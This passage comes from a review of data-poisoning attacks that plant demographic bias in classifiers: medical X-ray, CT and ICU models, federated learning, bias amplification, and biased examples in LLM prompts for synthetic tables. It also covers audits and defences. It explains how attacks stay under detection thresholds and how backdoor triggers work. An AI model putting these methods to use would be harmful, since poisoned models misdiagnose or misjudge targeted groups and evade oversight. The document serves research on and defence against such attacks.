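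The results for the false omission rate are less consistent. For the same age band, ν was 2.06 on the RSNA images but −1.83 on CheXpert and −0.43 on MIMIC. This rate depends on how common the disease is and how often the network misses it, which may be why the two measures disagree.

The bias against patients aged 0–20 did not transfer to CheXpert or MIMIC, because neither dataset includes children. The few images in that age band presumably come from patients aged 18 to 20, and the network treated them much like those in the 20–40 band. This does not show how the poisoned network would behave in another children's hospital.

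### Was the attack "undetectable"?

Kulkarni and colleagues call the planted bias undetectable, but they did not run any detection method against it. In slides for a talk on the study, they put the word "undetectability" beside bias selectivity, one of their measures of a successful attack. By "undetectable" they mean that the classifier performs worse on the target group while its overall performance stays the same. A developer who looks only at overall performance would miss such an attack.

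A developer who looks only at AUC could miss the underdiagnosis even when checking each group separately. At a flip rate of 75%, the false negative rate for female patients rose significantly, but their AUC did not change significantly. AUC depends only on how the network ranks patients. If the attack lowers the scores of all female patients, those with pneumonia may still score higher than those without it, so the AUC stays the same while more sick patients fall below the cut-off.

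Comparing each group's false negative rate with the overall rate might also fail to reveal the attack. Patients aged 0–20 started with a lower rate than the overall model. Their rate was still 4 points lower after the researchers flipped half of the group's pneumonia labels. At 75%, it was 5 points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The group's rate did rise significantly compared with its own rate before the attack, but a hospital can make that comparison only if it has a model trained on clean data.

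The damage may still be visible if the validation labels are poisoned too. Suppose 200 of 1,000 female patients in a validation set have pneumonia, the attacker relabels a random 100 of them as healthy, and the network misses 40% of all 200. It will also miss about 40 of the 100 who kept their labels, since they are a random sample of the sick patients, so the measured false negative rate will still be about 40%. The measured false omission rate, however, will be only about half the true rate, because the developer will count about 40 missed patients as healthy. An attacker who relabeled the clearest cases instead of a random sample could distort the false negative rate too.

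At the highest flip rates, the developer could detect the attack without a model, because a table of diagnoses by sex would show that pneumonia was rare or absent among female patients. At 5%, the recorded rate would fall only from 22.5% to 21.4%, and nobody would notice. But the significant effects that the researchers describe in detail are at 75%, and ν combines all seven rates into one slope, so it can't show that a 5% attack does any harm. The clearest evidence of harm therefore comes from attacks that would be easy to find in a dataset that records sex and age. Many medical datasets don't record these attributes, but an attacker could still infer them from the images.

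Even a developer who finds a gap may not suspect an attack, because unpoisoned classifiers often have large gaps too. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, the underdiagnosis rates of an unpoisoned chest X-ray model differed by about 20 points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports a 43-point gap in false negative rates between two age groups for retinal disease. The gaps by age and sex were under 2 points for skin images, where a planted bias might therefore be easier to notice.

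### Lung scans and skin images

In *Towards Fair Medical AI*, Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) tried a similar attack on lung cancer prediction, using CT scans from 12,498 people aged 55 to 74 in a US screening trial. An existing model had converted each scan into a list of 1,408 numbers, from which a linear classifier could identify the person's sex with an AUC of 0.999. The researchers trained another linear classifier on the same numbers to predict whether the person would have cancer within one or two years.

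The researchers flipped 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the cancer labels for one sex and left the other sex's unchanged. For cancer within a year, the equal opportunity difference between the sexes was 0.035 without poisoning and rose to nearly 1 as they flipped more of the men's labels. Flipping women's labels produced the same trend. They ran the test to evaluate a method for removing demographic information from the scans. In the attack on men, the method kept the difference at or below 0.046.

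A difference of nearly 1 means that the classifier detected almost all the cancers in one sex and almost none in the other, but it does not show which sex had its cancers missed. Zheng and colleagues say that they flipped labels at random, but not whether they changed only "cancer" to "no cancer" or flipped labels in both directions. If they flipped both ways, most of the false labels would mark healthy men as having cancer, because few people in a screening trial develop lung cancer within a year. The classifier might then flag nearly every man, including those with cancer. That would be overdiagnosis of men, but it would produce the same equal opportunity difference as underdiagnosis. The extreme values also come from the highest flip rates, as in the X-ray study.

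For skin images, the closest attack is Luo and Shu's backdoor, which changes predictions only when the attacker adds a trigger. Experiments without a trigger have simulated biased labelling, not an attack. *Evaluating the Fairness of Neural Collapse in Medical Image Classification* (2024) repeats the mislabelling experiment of Jones and colleagues on skin, retinal and chest images, with false labels in both the training and validation sets. Early in training, the mislabelled patients were further from the healthy ones in the network's internal representation, which suggests that the network was then learning mainly from the correct labels. The effect was larger in CheXpert, where 91% of the images were positive and the false labels therefore made up more of the dataset.

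### Health records

Most of the attacks on health records are backdoors. In *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021) attacked models that predict whether an intensive care patient will die in hospital. The records came from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital, and contained 17 measurements, such as temperature and oxygen saturation, over 48 hours. The trigger was a set of small changes to the recorded values. The researchers made the changes to each measurement follow its usual pattern over time, because random changes would look odd in a value such as height, which does not vary from hour to hour. With 5% of the training records poisoned, the trigger worked about 97% of the time on average.

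In their next attack, Joe, Park and colleagues used a pattern of missing values as the trigger, rather than the measurements themselves. Intensive care staff can't record everything, and about 57% of the values in these records are missing. Many models therefore receive a second table that marks which values staff measured and which a program filled in. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes the attack, which includes training a program to generate patterns that resemble real ones. Against the simplest model, the attack needed 0.4% poisoned data for a 98% success rate, compared with 3% for the earlier method. It is less likely to work on a model that does not take the second table as an input.

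They also aimed the attack at patients who weighed more than 80 kg. When they added the trigger only to heavier patients' records and changed the labels, the trigger affected lighter patients as well. They then also added it to some lighter patients' records but kept the correct labels, and the effect became much more specific to heavier patients. Xue and colleagues later used the same technique in BadFair and named it anti-poisoning.

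The researchers tested two versions of the targeted attack. The first made survivors look likely to die, and the second made dying patients look likely to survive. In most cases, the models' predictions for heavier patients with the trigger were worse than guessing. Two of the four models resisted the second version better. That version is also generally harder to conceal. Only 13.5% of the training records were deaths, so poisoning 5% of the data changed more than a third of them, and the models did worse on ordinary patients too.

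Weight is a proxy for sex, although it is not usually treated as a sensitive attribute. An attacker could choose recorded sex or age instead. As with BadFair, the harm would be limited to records that contain the trigger.

In *Trustworthy AI for medical decisions*, Muhammad, Ghergherehchi and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on a Parkinson's disease model that did not target any group. They flipped 5% of the training labels at random, using records from 1,084 people. On the poisoned data, a decision tree's accuracy was 81.5% without a fairness correction and 71.1% with one. They attribute the drop to poisoning, but the correction lowers accuracy even when there is no attack. The table separates the effects of poisoning and the correction, using race as the sensitive attribute.

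| Training method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned | Statistical parity difference, clean | Statistical parity difference, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.1% | 81.5% | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| With fairness correction | 74.6% | 71.1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Poisoning alone lowered accuracy by 0.6 points with ordinary training and by 3.5 points with the correction. It also undid part of the correction. If this result holds up, random label errors can weaken a fairness method. But the test set had only about 217 people, the researchers give no margin of error for the gaps, and some of their tables list true positive rates of around 0.05 next to recall of around 70%, although these are the same quantity.

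### Experiments and scenarios in the 2026 framework

Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that an attacker can compromise a health care model with 100 to 500 poisoned examples, regardless of the dataset's size. The numbers in their framework have different kinds of support.

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 100–500 examples, 70–95% success against convolutional networks, the family that includes DenseNet121 | Laboratory tests on general image benchmarks, with some medical images |
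| 200–400 examples, 65–85% success against vision transformers, a newer kind of image network | Tests on general image benchmarks |
| 250–500 examples, 60–80% success against language models | Tests on standard text datasets |
| 250 examples, at least 60% success when one of several institutions training a shared model is malicious | Simulation |
| 250–300 images in a million make a pneumonia classifier miss cases in chosen groups | Hypothetical scenario |
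| 6–12 months before anyone detects that attack | Expert judgement |

The success rates in the first four rows are all for backdoors, whose triggers, unlike sex and age, do not appear in the clean records. Abtahi and colleagues argue that dataset size doesn't matter because training repeats each poisoned example several times. But it repeats each clean example equally often, so the ratio of poisoned to clean examples stays the same.

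In the pneumonia scenario, if half the patients in a million images are women and 22.5% of them have pneumonia, 250 false labels would be a flip rate of 0.2%. The lowest rate above zero that Kulkarni and colleagues tested was 5%. Their experiment therefore does not support the idea that so few false labels could bias a classifier against women in general, although a backdoor that also needs a trigger might work.

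Some of the citations are also weaker than they look. The main source for the vision transformer figures is a 2018 paper that predates vision transformers, though the table refers to other studies in a supplement. One of the two sources for the claim that prior work has poisoned medical imaging models with small samples is a study by Gichoya and colleagues, who predicted race from X-rays and did no poisoning.

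In the framework's pathology example, also hypothetical, one hospital corrupts a shared model so that every participating hospital misclassifies rare cancers. Abtahi and colleagues have medium confidence in this scenario because it relies on studies from related fields. They have low confidence in their scenarios about organ transplants and the rationing of intensive care.

The framework is more useful for describing where false data could enter, because hospitals collect training data from many departments and sites. Kulkarni and colleagues add that software often extracts labels from written reports, and that deliberate changes can look like ordinary errors made by the software or by clinicians.

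### Incidents and harm to patients

None of these studies reports a confirmed case of planted bias in a working clinical classifier. The experiments all used research datasets, and Abtahi and colleagues describe their scenarios as projections, "not documented incidents". The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because planted bias can look like ordinary bias and hospitals may not check for either.

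The experiments also measured model errors rather than harm to patients. The RSNA labels mark shadows on the lung that look like pneumonia, but a doctor diagnosing pneumonia would also consider the patient's symptoms and other tests. A false negative in the X-ray study therefore means that the model missed a sign in an image, and the doctor may still make the right diagnosis.

The harm depends on how the hospital uses the classifier's output. If an attack raises the false negative rate for women from 20% to 30%, the classifier misses another 100 cases among every 1,000 women with pneumonia.

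- If the hospital uses the classifier only to decide which images radiologists read first, those 100 women wait longer.
- If a radiologist reads every image and catches 90% of the classifier's misses, ten of the 100 are still missed.
- If nobody reads the images that the classifier marks as "no finding", all 100 go unread.

The second case assumes that the radiologist's judgement is independent of the classifier's. A radiologist who trusts the classifier might overlook a shadow they would otherwise have noticed. Measuring this effect would require studies of clinicians at work, and none of the attack experiments included clinicians.

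The harm from the other models also depends on how their predictions are used. A falsely low cancer risk matters most if the clinic uses it to postpone the next scan. A falsely low risk of death could delay treatment if the hospital uses it to decide who needs attention first, but may change little if staff are already watching the patient closely.

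## How a small bias grows and spreads

An attacker who wants to avoid notice would plant only a small association, and the damage would depend on how much the classifier amplifies it. Suppose that in a poisoned loan file, 55% of women and 45% of men default. A classifier that predicts default at those same rates keeps the bias at its original size, while one that predicts default for 66% of women and 34% of men amplifies it. Even without growing, the bias can spread to another model if a developer trains that model on the classifier's predictions or on artificial records that imitate the poisoned file.

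### From a 10-point gap to a 100-point gap

Most classifiers predict the more likely label. If 55% of women and 45% of men in the lender's data default, and sex is the only information about an applicant, the most accurate rule is to predict default for every woman and repayment for every man. This rule is right 55% of the time, but it turns a 10-point gap in the data into a 100-point gap in the predictions. A classifier that predicted default at random for 55% of women and 45% of men would keep the gap at 10 points, but it would be right only 50.5% of the time.

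Real classifiers have other features, and better features leave less work for sex to do. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out how far the most accurate possible classifier over-predicts the commoner label. They assumed that the features are independent and normally distributed within each class. The excess is

B = 1 − p − (1 − p)Φ(β + D/2) − pΦ(β − D/2), where β = −ln(p/(1 − p))/D.

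Here p is the share of examples with the more common label, D is the distance between the two classes' average features in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below z. With p = 0.75 and D = 0.5, the classifier predicts the more common label almost every time. With p = 0.5, it predicts neither label more often than that label occurs in the data.

The formula applies within each sex as well as to the whole population. The table applies it to the loan file, with equal numbers of men and women. The last column assumes that the attacker caused the whole skew, meaning that men and women in the real population default equally often.

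| Accuracy of the other features alone | Women predicted to default | Men predicted to default | Gap (points) | Gap among real applicants (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 100% | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 55% | 79% | 21% | 58 | 57 |
| 60% | 66% | 34% | 32 | 30 |
| 69% | 59% | 41% | 18 | 14 |
| 84% | 56% | 44% | 12 | 5 |

An attacker with a poisoning budget of 10% can create a skew almost this large, as in the naive Bayes example, where 54.5% of one group ended up with label 1. This produces a gap of 30 points or more among real applicants if the features are weak, but if they are strong, the gap is smaller than the one the attacker planted.

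The bias grows because the classifier has to answer yes or no. Its predicted probabilities would average 55% for women and 45% for men in the poisoned file, so the bias would not grow if the lender used them directly, for example to set interest rates. Leino and colleagues call this kind of amplification unavoidable, because any correction makes the classifier less accurate on data like its training data. A planted skew is still worth correcting, because it makes the training data misrepresent the population.

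### Many weak features

Training can also amplify a bias when the two labels are equally common. Leino and colleagues traced this to stochastic gradient descent, a standard training method that adjusts the model's weights after each example or small batch. With too little data, the method overweights features that barely predict the label. These errors mostly cancel if the weak features point in both directions, but they add up if most point towards the same label.

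In one test, each label had one strong feature, and 1,000 weak features all pointed towards label 1. Half the examples had label 1, but the model predicted it for about 74%. The excess shrank with more training data and was smaller with some other training methods.

Removing weak features often helped. On a prostate cancer dataset where 51% of examples had the more common label, the model over-predicted that label by 47 points and was right 52.7% of the time. Keeping only the most influential features cut the over-prediction to 10 points and raised accuracy to 90.2%. Only 44% of the dataset's features pointed towards the over-predicted label, so a majority of features favouring that label can't explain the bias in this case.

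These experiments measured over-prediction of a label for everyone, not a gap between groups. But weak proxies for a sensitive attribute can add up in a similar way. If 11 independent features each match a person's sex 60% of the time, their majority vote will match it 75% of the time. With 101 such features, the figure rises to 98%. An attacker could therefore link sex to default through many columns, none of which looks like a strong proxy.

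### When the group is easier to recognise than the class

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues planted associations of known strength in three collections of small images for *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022). They randomly labelled each original class positive or negative, then created two groups by inverting the brightness and colours of some images. They inverted positive images at a rate of ½ − ε and negative images at ½ + ε, so inversion carries no information about the label at ε = 0 and determines it at ε = ½. They measured amplification as the difference between the skew in the network's predictions and the skew in the true labels.

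The networks amplified the association at every strength between ε = 0, where there was nothing to amplify, and ε = ½, where the association was already perfect and could not grow. On the harder of the two image collections, the networks slightly weakened a perfect association, probably because they sometimes failed to recognise an inverted image.

Amplification was strongest early in training. The networks quickly became accurate on images whose group matched their usual label, and learned the others much more slowly. Hall and colleagues suspected that this was because inversion is easier to recognise than the object in an image. They tested this by having the networks predict inversion, with the objects defining the groups. After this swap, the networks weakened the association early in training.

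In a second test, Hall and colleagues blended a photograph showing the class with one showing the group. When the class photograph was more visible, the predictions were less skewed than the data. As the group photograph became more visible, the skew grew and eventually exceeded that of the data. The group may also be easier to recognize than the class in chest X-rays, because networks can identify a patient's sex from them almost perfectly and find disease less reliably, but the experiments did not include medical images.

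Small and large networks both amplified the bias more than medium-sized ones. Hall and colleagues suggest that small networks rely on the easiest feature, while large ones have enough capacity to use the group as well as the class. Amplification was lower with very small or very large training sets. Developers can tune these settings, but the penalty on large weights that minimised amplification was almost three times the one that maximised accuracy.

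The test images had the same association as the training images. A poisoned classifier is used on a population where the association is weaker or absent, so these results show how training changes a skew but not how many more errors a poisoned classifier would make.

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) measures amplification differently, as the gap in error between two groups when one model serves both, divided by the gap when each group has its own model. A ratio above 1 counts as amplification. In the paper's theory of linear models, this can happen even when the groups are the same size and the data contain no spurious association. Choosing the right penalty on large weights or stopping training at the right time can prevent it. Stopping early would have increased amplification in Hall and colleagues' main experiment, but that experiment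 measured a different quantity, so the two results don't conflict.

### Feedback loops

A classifier's outputs can become the training labels for its successor. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) describes an image-tagging program whose users post its tags online, where the developer later collects them as training data. Suppose the program can't tell nurses from doctors in pictures of female health workers, and two thirds of those pictures show nurses. If it always picks the likelier tag, it will tag them all as nurses, and the next training set will have a larger share of pictures labeled as nurses. Tagging a random two thirds as nurses would leave the share unchanged.

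In their model, each round adds m examples with human labels and k examples with labels from the latest classifier. The calibration error δ is the most by which the bias in a classifier's labels can differ from the bias in its training data. The total growth in bias can never exceed

((m + k)/m) × δ.

The bias stays bounded because human labels keep diluting it. Suppose each round adds m human labels and k classifier labels, and let b be the extra bias in the training data once it has stopped changing. The classifier's labels then have an extra bias of at most b + δ, and the human labels have none. New data must have the same extra bias as the old, so in the worst case b = (b + δ) × k/(m + k), which gives b = kδ/m. Adding δ for the classifier's own error gives the bound, δ(m + k)/m. If δ is 2 percentage points, the bias can grow by at most 4 points when half the new labels come from the classifier,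 and by at most 10 points when 80% do. Without human labels, there is no limit. The proof assumes that δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows.

Taori and Hashimoto tested this on biases that nobody had planted to cause harm:

| Task | Bias measured | In the data | First model | After feedback, 50% model labels | After feedback, 80% model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small images, 90 rounds | Share labelled "dog" | 50% | About 50% | Up 0.3 points | Up 0.8 points |
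| Photographs of activities, 16 rounds | Share labelled "female", in activities with a female majority | 70% | 90% | 95% | 97% |

The dog classifier was stable because its mistakes roughly matched the proportions in its training data. The activity classifier had a calibration error of about 20 points from the start, so the bound allowed growth past 100% and set no useful limit. Even so, 16 rounds of feedback added only 5 to 7 points, while ordinary amplification in the first model added 20. Predictions for activities with a male majority became more male.

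The way a model generates its output also affects how much a bias grows. When a language model completed sentences by sampling, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most likely completion, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeded the estimated bound.

Unlike these biases, a planted bias may be absent from new human labels. In the loan example, suppose half the new labels come from the poisoned classifier and half from clean human records. If the other features are 60% accurate, the classifier's labels have a gap of 30 points and the human labels have none, so the new data have a gap of 15 points. The poisoned file had a gap of 10 points, so the bias grows. If the other features are 84% accurate, the new data have a gap of only 2.5 points, and the planted bias fades.

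Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied a harsher loop with a small language model. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. In each later round, the model wrote a new set of biographies and was then trained on them. To measure bias, they had it predict the profession in real biographies, then averaged the squared difference in true positive rates between men and women across professions.

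When the model continued the openings of human biographies, this measure rose from 13.2 to 15.8 after one round and 19.4 after five. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed after the first round, which supports the researchers' warning that bias can grow before a model visibly deteriorates. When the model instead wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples, the measure rose to 18.8 after two rounds but fell to 13.5 after five. By then, the model had become much worse at both the profession task and the knowledge test, so the fall was not a recovery.

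### From a prompt to a synthetic table to a classifier

Mohus and colleagues planted associations in image generators but did not train a classifier on the output. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) tested both steps with tabular data. A developer with only 80 records can put them in a language model's prompt and ask for thousands more like them. If several people supply the records, one of them can supply biased ones.

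In the COMPAS test, the attacker's records described African-American offenders who had reoffended. Their other details were plausible, such as three to eight previous offences and no juvenile felonies. The attacker controlled 24 or 48 of the 80 examples in the prompt (30% or 60%). The language model then generated 5,000 records, and the researchers trained a random forest on them and tested it on real offenders. The table gives the size of the statistical parity difference between African-Americans and everyone else.

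| Language model | Synthetic table: 0%, 30%, 60% biased examples | Classifier: 0%, 30%, 60% biased examples |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-8B | 0.13, 0.25, 0.33 | 0.12, 0.32, 0.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.19, 0.38, 0.43 | 0.05, 0.27, 0.35 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.14, 0.25, 0.41 | 0.23, 0.27, 0.43 |
| Qwen-70B | 0.51, 0.72, 0.85 | 0.34, 0.43, 0.57 |

The classifiers' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, changed by no more than 0.03 between 0% and 60%, so a developer watching only that score would not notice the effect. Removing race from the inputs reduced the effect but left a small increase, presumably because other details in the attacker's records acted as proxies for race.

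The bias did not always reach the classifier. On the Adult census data, making 60% of the examples biased raised the gap in Mixtral's synthetic table from 0.17 to 0.33, but the classifier's gap fell slightly, from 0.16 to 0.14. On a diabetes dataset, the attack shrank the gap in both the table and the classifier. The attacker had linked diabetes to people aged 21 to 30, who had the diagnosis less often in the real data, so the planted association partly cancelled a real one, and the smaller gap does not prove that the attack failed.

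Some of the COMPAS figures are also uncertain. The random forest's gap rose from 0.12 to 0.29 in the main results, but fell from 0.52 to 0.41 in a separate comparison of classifiers that used Granite's synthetic data at 0% and 60%. The gaps for the other three classifiers in that comparison rose by 0.04 to 0.10.

The attacker needs only a few records, but they must make up a large share of the prompt. The researchers also redrew the examples every ten requests, so a real attacker would have to maintain that share each time the examples changed. In separate tests, the language models mostly copied the skew in their examples, and did so more closely when the prompt contained more examples.

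### One participant in federated learning

Hospitals or banks that can't pool their records can train a shared model through federated learning. A central server sends the current model to the participants, each one trains it on local records and returns the changes, and the server averages them. The records never reach the server, so a participant can return biased changes without altering any data. This is model poisoning rather than data poisoning, but it can bias the shared model for everyone who uses it.

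*Attacks on fairness in Federated Learning* (2023) reports large differences in accuracy between subpopulations when an attacker controlled one participant out of 3, 10 or 30. The attacker has to predict what the others will send, which worked best with three participants because each then had more data.

In *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (Kasyap, Fang and colleagues, 2025), the malicious participant minimises the ordinary training loss minus a multiple of the gap between groups. The table gives results for ten participants who trained on the Adult dataset for 50 rounds, with plain averaging.

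| How participants divided the data | Malicious participants | Statistical parity difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0.371 | 70.8% |
| At random | 1 | 0.443 | 72.4% |
| At random | 2 | 0.498 | 71.3% |
| By an attribute | 0 | 0.314 | 72.3% |
| By an attribute | 1 | 0.591 | 59.6% |
| By an attribute | 2 | 0.986 | 50.3% |

When the data was divided randomly, one participant widened the gap by 7 points without lowering accuracy. But always predicting low income would be right about 75% of the time on this dataset, so unless the accuracy figures weight both classes equally, the shared model was already poor. When each participant held data on different kinds of people, which is more realistic for banks in different regions, the damage was greater but the drop in accuracy would be obvious.

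The paper's headline claim of a 90% increase in bias comes from another dataset, where the gap rose from 0.001 to 0.010. The researchers got 90% by dividing the increase by the final value, but the absolute change was under one percentage point. Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026) repeat the 90% figure in *Fairis* to argue for their own defence.

In *EAB-FL*, Meerza and Liu (2024) tried to hide the bias in parts of the network that contribute little to its predictions. Each malicious participant first trains normally, then finds the local examples that most hurt the model's performance on the target group. It trains on those examples again, with penalties that confine the changes to the little-used parts and keep the result close to an honest participant's update.

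For comparison, malicious participants ran two data poisoning attacks on their own records: the gradient attack by Solans and colleagues and the anchoring attack by Mehrabi and colleagues. The table gives the equal opportunity difference of the shared model.

| Dataset and attribute | No attack | Gradient attack | Anchoring | EAB-FL | Accuracy: no attack, EAB-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, gender | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 91%, 88% |
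| Adult, race | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 83%, 80% |
| UTKFace, race | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 87%, 84% |

The data poisoning attacks widened the gap by only 1 to 5 points and reduced accuracy more than EAB-FL did. Meerza and Liu think honest participants' updates diluted the attacks' effect. A hospital may therefore do little to a shared model by mislabeling its own records, but it can do much more by tampering with the updates it sends.

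In these results, every participant had some chance of being malicious in a given round, so the effect does not come from a single malicious participant. The chance was 20% for Adult and UTKFace. For CelebA, the paper gives 10% in one place and 30% in another for the same result.

### Which steps researchers have tested together

Direct experiments, such as those by Chan and Tong, support the claim that altering training data can bias a classifier. Of the experiments here, only the prompt experiment by Recasens and colleagues follows a deliberate bias through two models in succession. The federated experiments show that a malicious participant can affect a shared model, but the successful attacks altered updates rather than records. Kulkarni and colleagues showed that a poisoned X-ray network can keep its bias on other hospitals' images, but this doesn't involve a second model.

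A small amount of poison could bias a classifier, training could amplify the bias, and the classifier's outputs could then bias its successors. This longer chain is inferred from separate studies. Hall and colleagues planted an association and measured amplification, but they stopped after one model and tested it on equally skewed data. Taori and Hashimoto followed many generations of models, but they did not plant the biases, and the new human labels kept the original skew. To test the chain, researchers would need to poison the first dataset, let the classifier label part of the next one, and add clean human labels in each round.

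## Detecting and limiting planted associations

How well a developer can defend against a planted association depends mainly on what information they have. If they know which group each person belongs to and have a set of trustworthy labels, they can measure the damage directly. With only the training data, they must make assumptions about the attack, and most published defences are based on assumptions that suit other kinds of poisoning.

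### Auditing each group

An audit by group compares a classifier's error rates across groups, using labelled cases kept out of training. The auditor needs to know which group each case belongs to and needs labels that the attacker hasn't altered. If the dataset was poisoned before it was split into training and test sets, its held-out cases can't be used.

An audit can find a gap between groups whatever its cause, so it can't distinguish an attack from historical bias. It will also miss damage that affects every group equally, and backdoors whose triggers aren't in the test cases.

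If the records list the attribute, the auditor can also change only that entry and see whether the prediction changes. This test doesn't require correct labels, but it won't detect a classifier that uses a proxy such as district, and there is no simple way to run it on an X-ray.

### How many positive cases an audit needs

Suppose an attack raises a group's false negative rate from 20% to 30%. If an audit includes 50 members of the group who have the disease, the classifier will miss about 15 of them instead of 10. A hospital that knows the normal rate is 20% might investigate at 16 or more misses, the lowest threshold that keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5%. It would then detect the attack only 43% of the time. With 1,000 such patients, the classifier would miss about 300 instead of 200, and the hospital would almost certainly notice.

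Hospitals rarely know the normal rate so exactly, and usually have to compare two groups. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

positive cases, where p₁ and p₂ are the two false negative rates. The table assumes a rate of 20% in the unaffected group.

| Rate in the affected group | Positives needed per group | People needed per group if 22.5% have the disease | People needed per group if 1% have it |
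|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 6,500 | 29,000 | 650,000 |
| 25% | 1,090 | 4,850 | 109,000 |
| 30% | 290 | 1,290 | 29,000 |
| 40% | 79 | 350 | 7,900 |

With 50 positives in each group, an audit has about a 21% chance of detecting an increase in the rate from 20% to 30%. With about 30 positives, as Kulkarni and colleagues had for girls and young women, the rate would have to reach about 53% for the audit to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

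Checking more groups also produces more false alarms. Kulkarni and colleagues targeted 17 groups. If an auditor tested all 17 at the 5% level and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 58%. Dividing the 5% by 17 keeps that chance below 5%, but the number of positives needed to detect a rise to 30% increases from 290 to about 540 per group.

### Relabelling a sample

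A developer without trustworthy labels can pay experts to relabel some records. In the X-ray study, flipping 5% of the female patients' pneumonia labels would put about 91 false labels among roughly 6,350 images marked "no finding", or 1.4%. An expert who checked 209 of these images at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false label.

Medical datasets contain ordinary labeling mistakes, so a false label doesn't prove an attack. Suppose 2% of "no finding" labels are wrong for both sexes, and an attack raises the error rate to 3.4% for female patients. Experts would have to check about 2,100 images per sex to detect the difference reliably. If the attacker had flipped 25% of the labels, about 170 images per sex would be enough.

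Experts relabelling the data could save time by starting with records where a classifier's prediction differs from the label. But a classifier that has learned the planted association will tend to predict the false labels, so this search may miss them. Relabelling also can't reveal adversarial sampling, in which every label is correct.

### Filtering with a clean validation set

A clean validation set can help a developer decide which training records to remove. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Classification Against Poisoning Attacks*, developed a method called Robust Fair Classification, which searches for unusual records separately within each combination of group and label. It repeats these steps:

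1. In each combination, find the direction in which the records vary most. A cluster of poisoned records can stretch the data in that direction.
2. Mark the records furthest out at each end as two candidate sets for removal.
3. Remove one candidate set at a time, retrain the fair classifier, and score it on the clean validation set. The score is accuracy minus a penalty for unfairness above a set tolerance.
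4. Permanently remove the set that gives the best score.

With two groups and two labels, each round requires eight retrainings. The researchers tested the method against their own F-Attack, which picks records that a fair classifier will get badly wrong, and against Min-Max, an older attack on accuracy. They compared it with SEVER, which filters out records with an unusual effect on the classifier's weights. The table gives accuracy and the equal opportunity difference between women and men on the Adult data at ε = 0.15.

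| Attack | No defence | SEVER | Robust Fair Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7%, 0.037 | 81.2%, 0.040 | 81.1%, 0.041 |
| Min-Max, poison marked male | 78.7%, 0.163 | 78.3%, 0.022 | 79.6%, 0.059 |
| F-Attack, poison marked female | 68.6%, 0.047 | 76.5%, 0.048 | 80.0%, 0.037 |
| F-Attack, poison marked male | 77.5%, 0.221 | 75.5%, 0.091 | 79.5%, 0.053 |
| F-Attack adapted to this defence | 78.8%, 0.240 | 76.5%, 0.073 | 80.2%, 0.055 |

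The defence kept accuracy within about two points of the unpoisoned classifier's and the gap at or below 0.06. It helped less on COMPAS, where the researchers measured how far any racial group's true positive rate was from the average. One version of F-Attack raised this difference from 0.135 to 0.198, and the defence reduced it to 0.152.

Realistic relabelled records may be too ordinary for this method to find. Xu and colleagues proved that poisoned records will score higher than clean ones, on average, if the centres of the two groups are far enough apart. If there is one poisoned record for every ten clean ones in a combination, the distance must exceed 3.7 standard deviations. Flipping the labels of randomly chosen people puts them among people with the opposite true label, so the centres are roughly as far apart as the two classes. If both classes are normally distributed with the same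 spread, a classifier could be about 97% accurate at that distance. Few lending or medical tasks are that easy, so the proof usually won't cover label flipping. The experiments also used only linear classifiers.

### Removing the effect of the attribute

A developer who knows people's groups but not which labels are correct can try to stop the classifier from using the sensitive attribute. Grabowicz and Perello (2021), in *Resilience of Supervised Learning Algorithms to Discriminatory Poisoning of Training Data*, gave the classifier the attribute and then averaged out its effect. They trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs after relabelling half of the blond men as "not blond", with marks in the corners of each image to indicate the person's gender. To classify a photograph, their method averages the network's predictions for both possible marks, using the same weights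 for everyone.

For example, suppose a photograph has a 90% chance of showing blond hair. A network trained on the false labels might give 45% with the male mark and 90% with the female mark. The average is 67.5%, so the answer is "blond" whether the photograph shows a man or a woman. If the attacker had relabelled 90% of blond men, the two predictions would be 9% and 90%, and their average would be 49.5%, just below the 50% needed to answer "blond".

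With large marks, the error rate was nearly as low as for a network trained on correct labels. With small marks, the network presumably inferred gender from the face instead, and the method gave no benefit.

Zheng and colleagues removed demographic information before training the cancer classifier. Their program compresses the 1,408 numbers that describe each lung scan into 500. A second program is trained to predict sex and age from the compressed version, while the first is trained to prevent this and still keep enough information to reconstruct the original numbers. In the label-flipping attack on men, the equal opportunity difference never exceeded 0.046 with this defence, compared with nearly 1 without it.

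The defence didn't remove all the demographic information. A simple classifier could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.669, down from 0.999, and the average error in predicting age rose only from 2.7 to 4.2 years. Zheng and colleagues did not test race.

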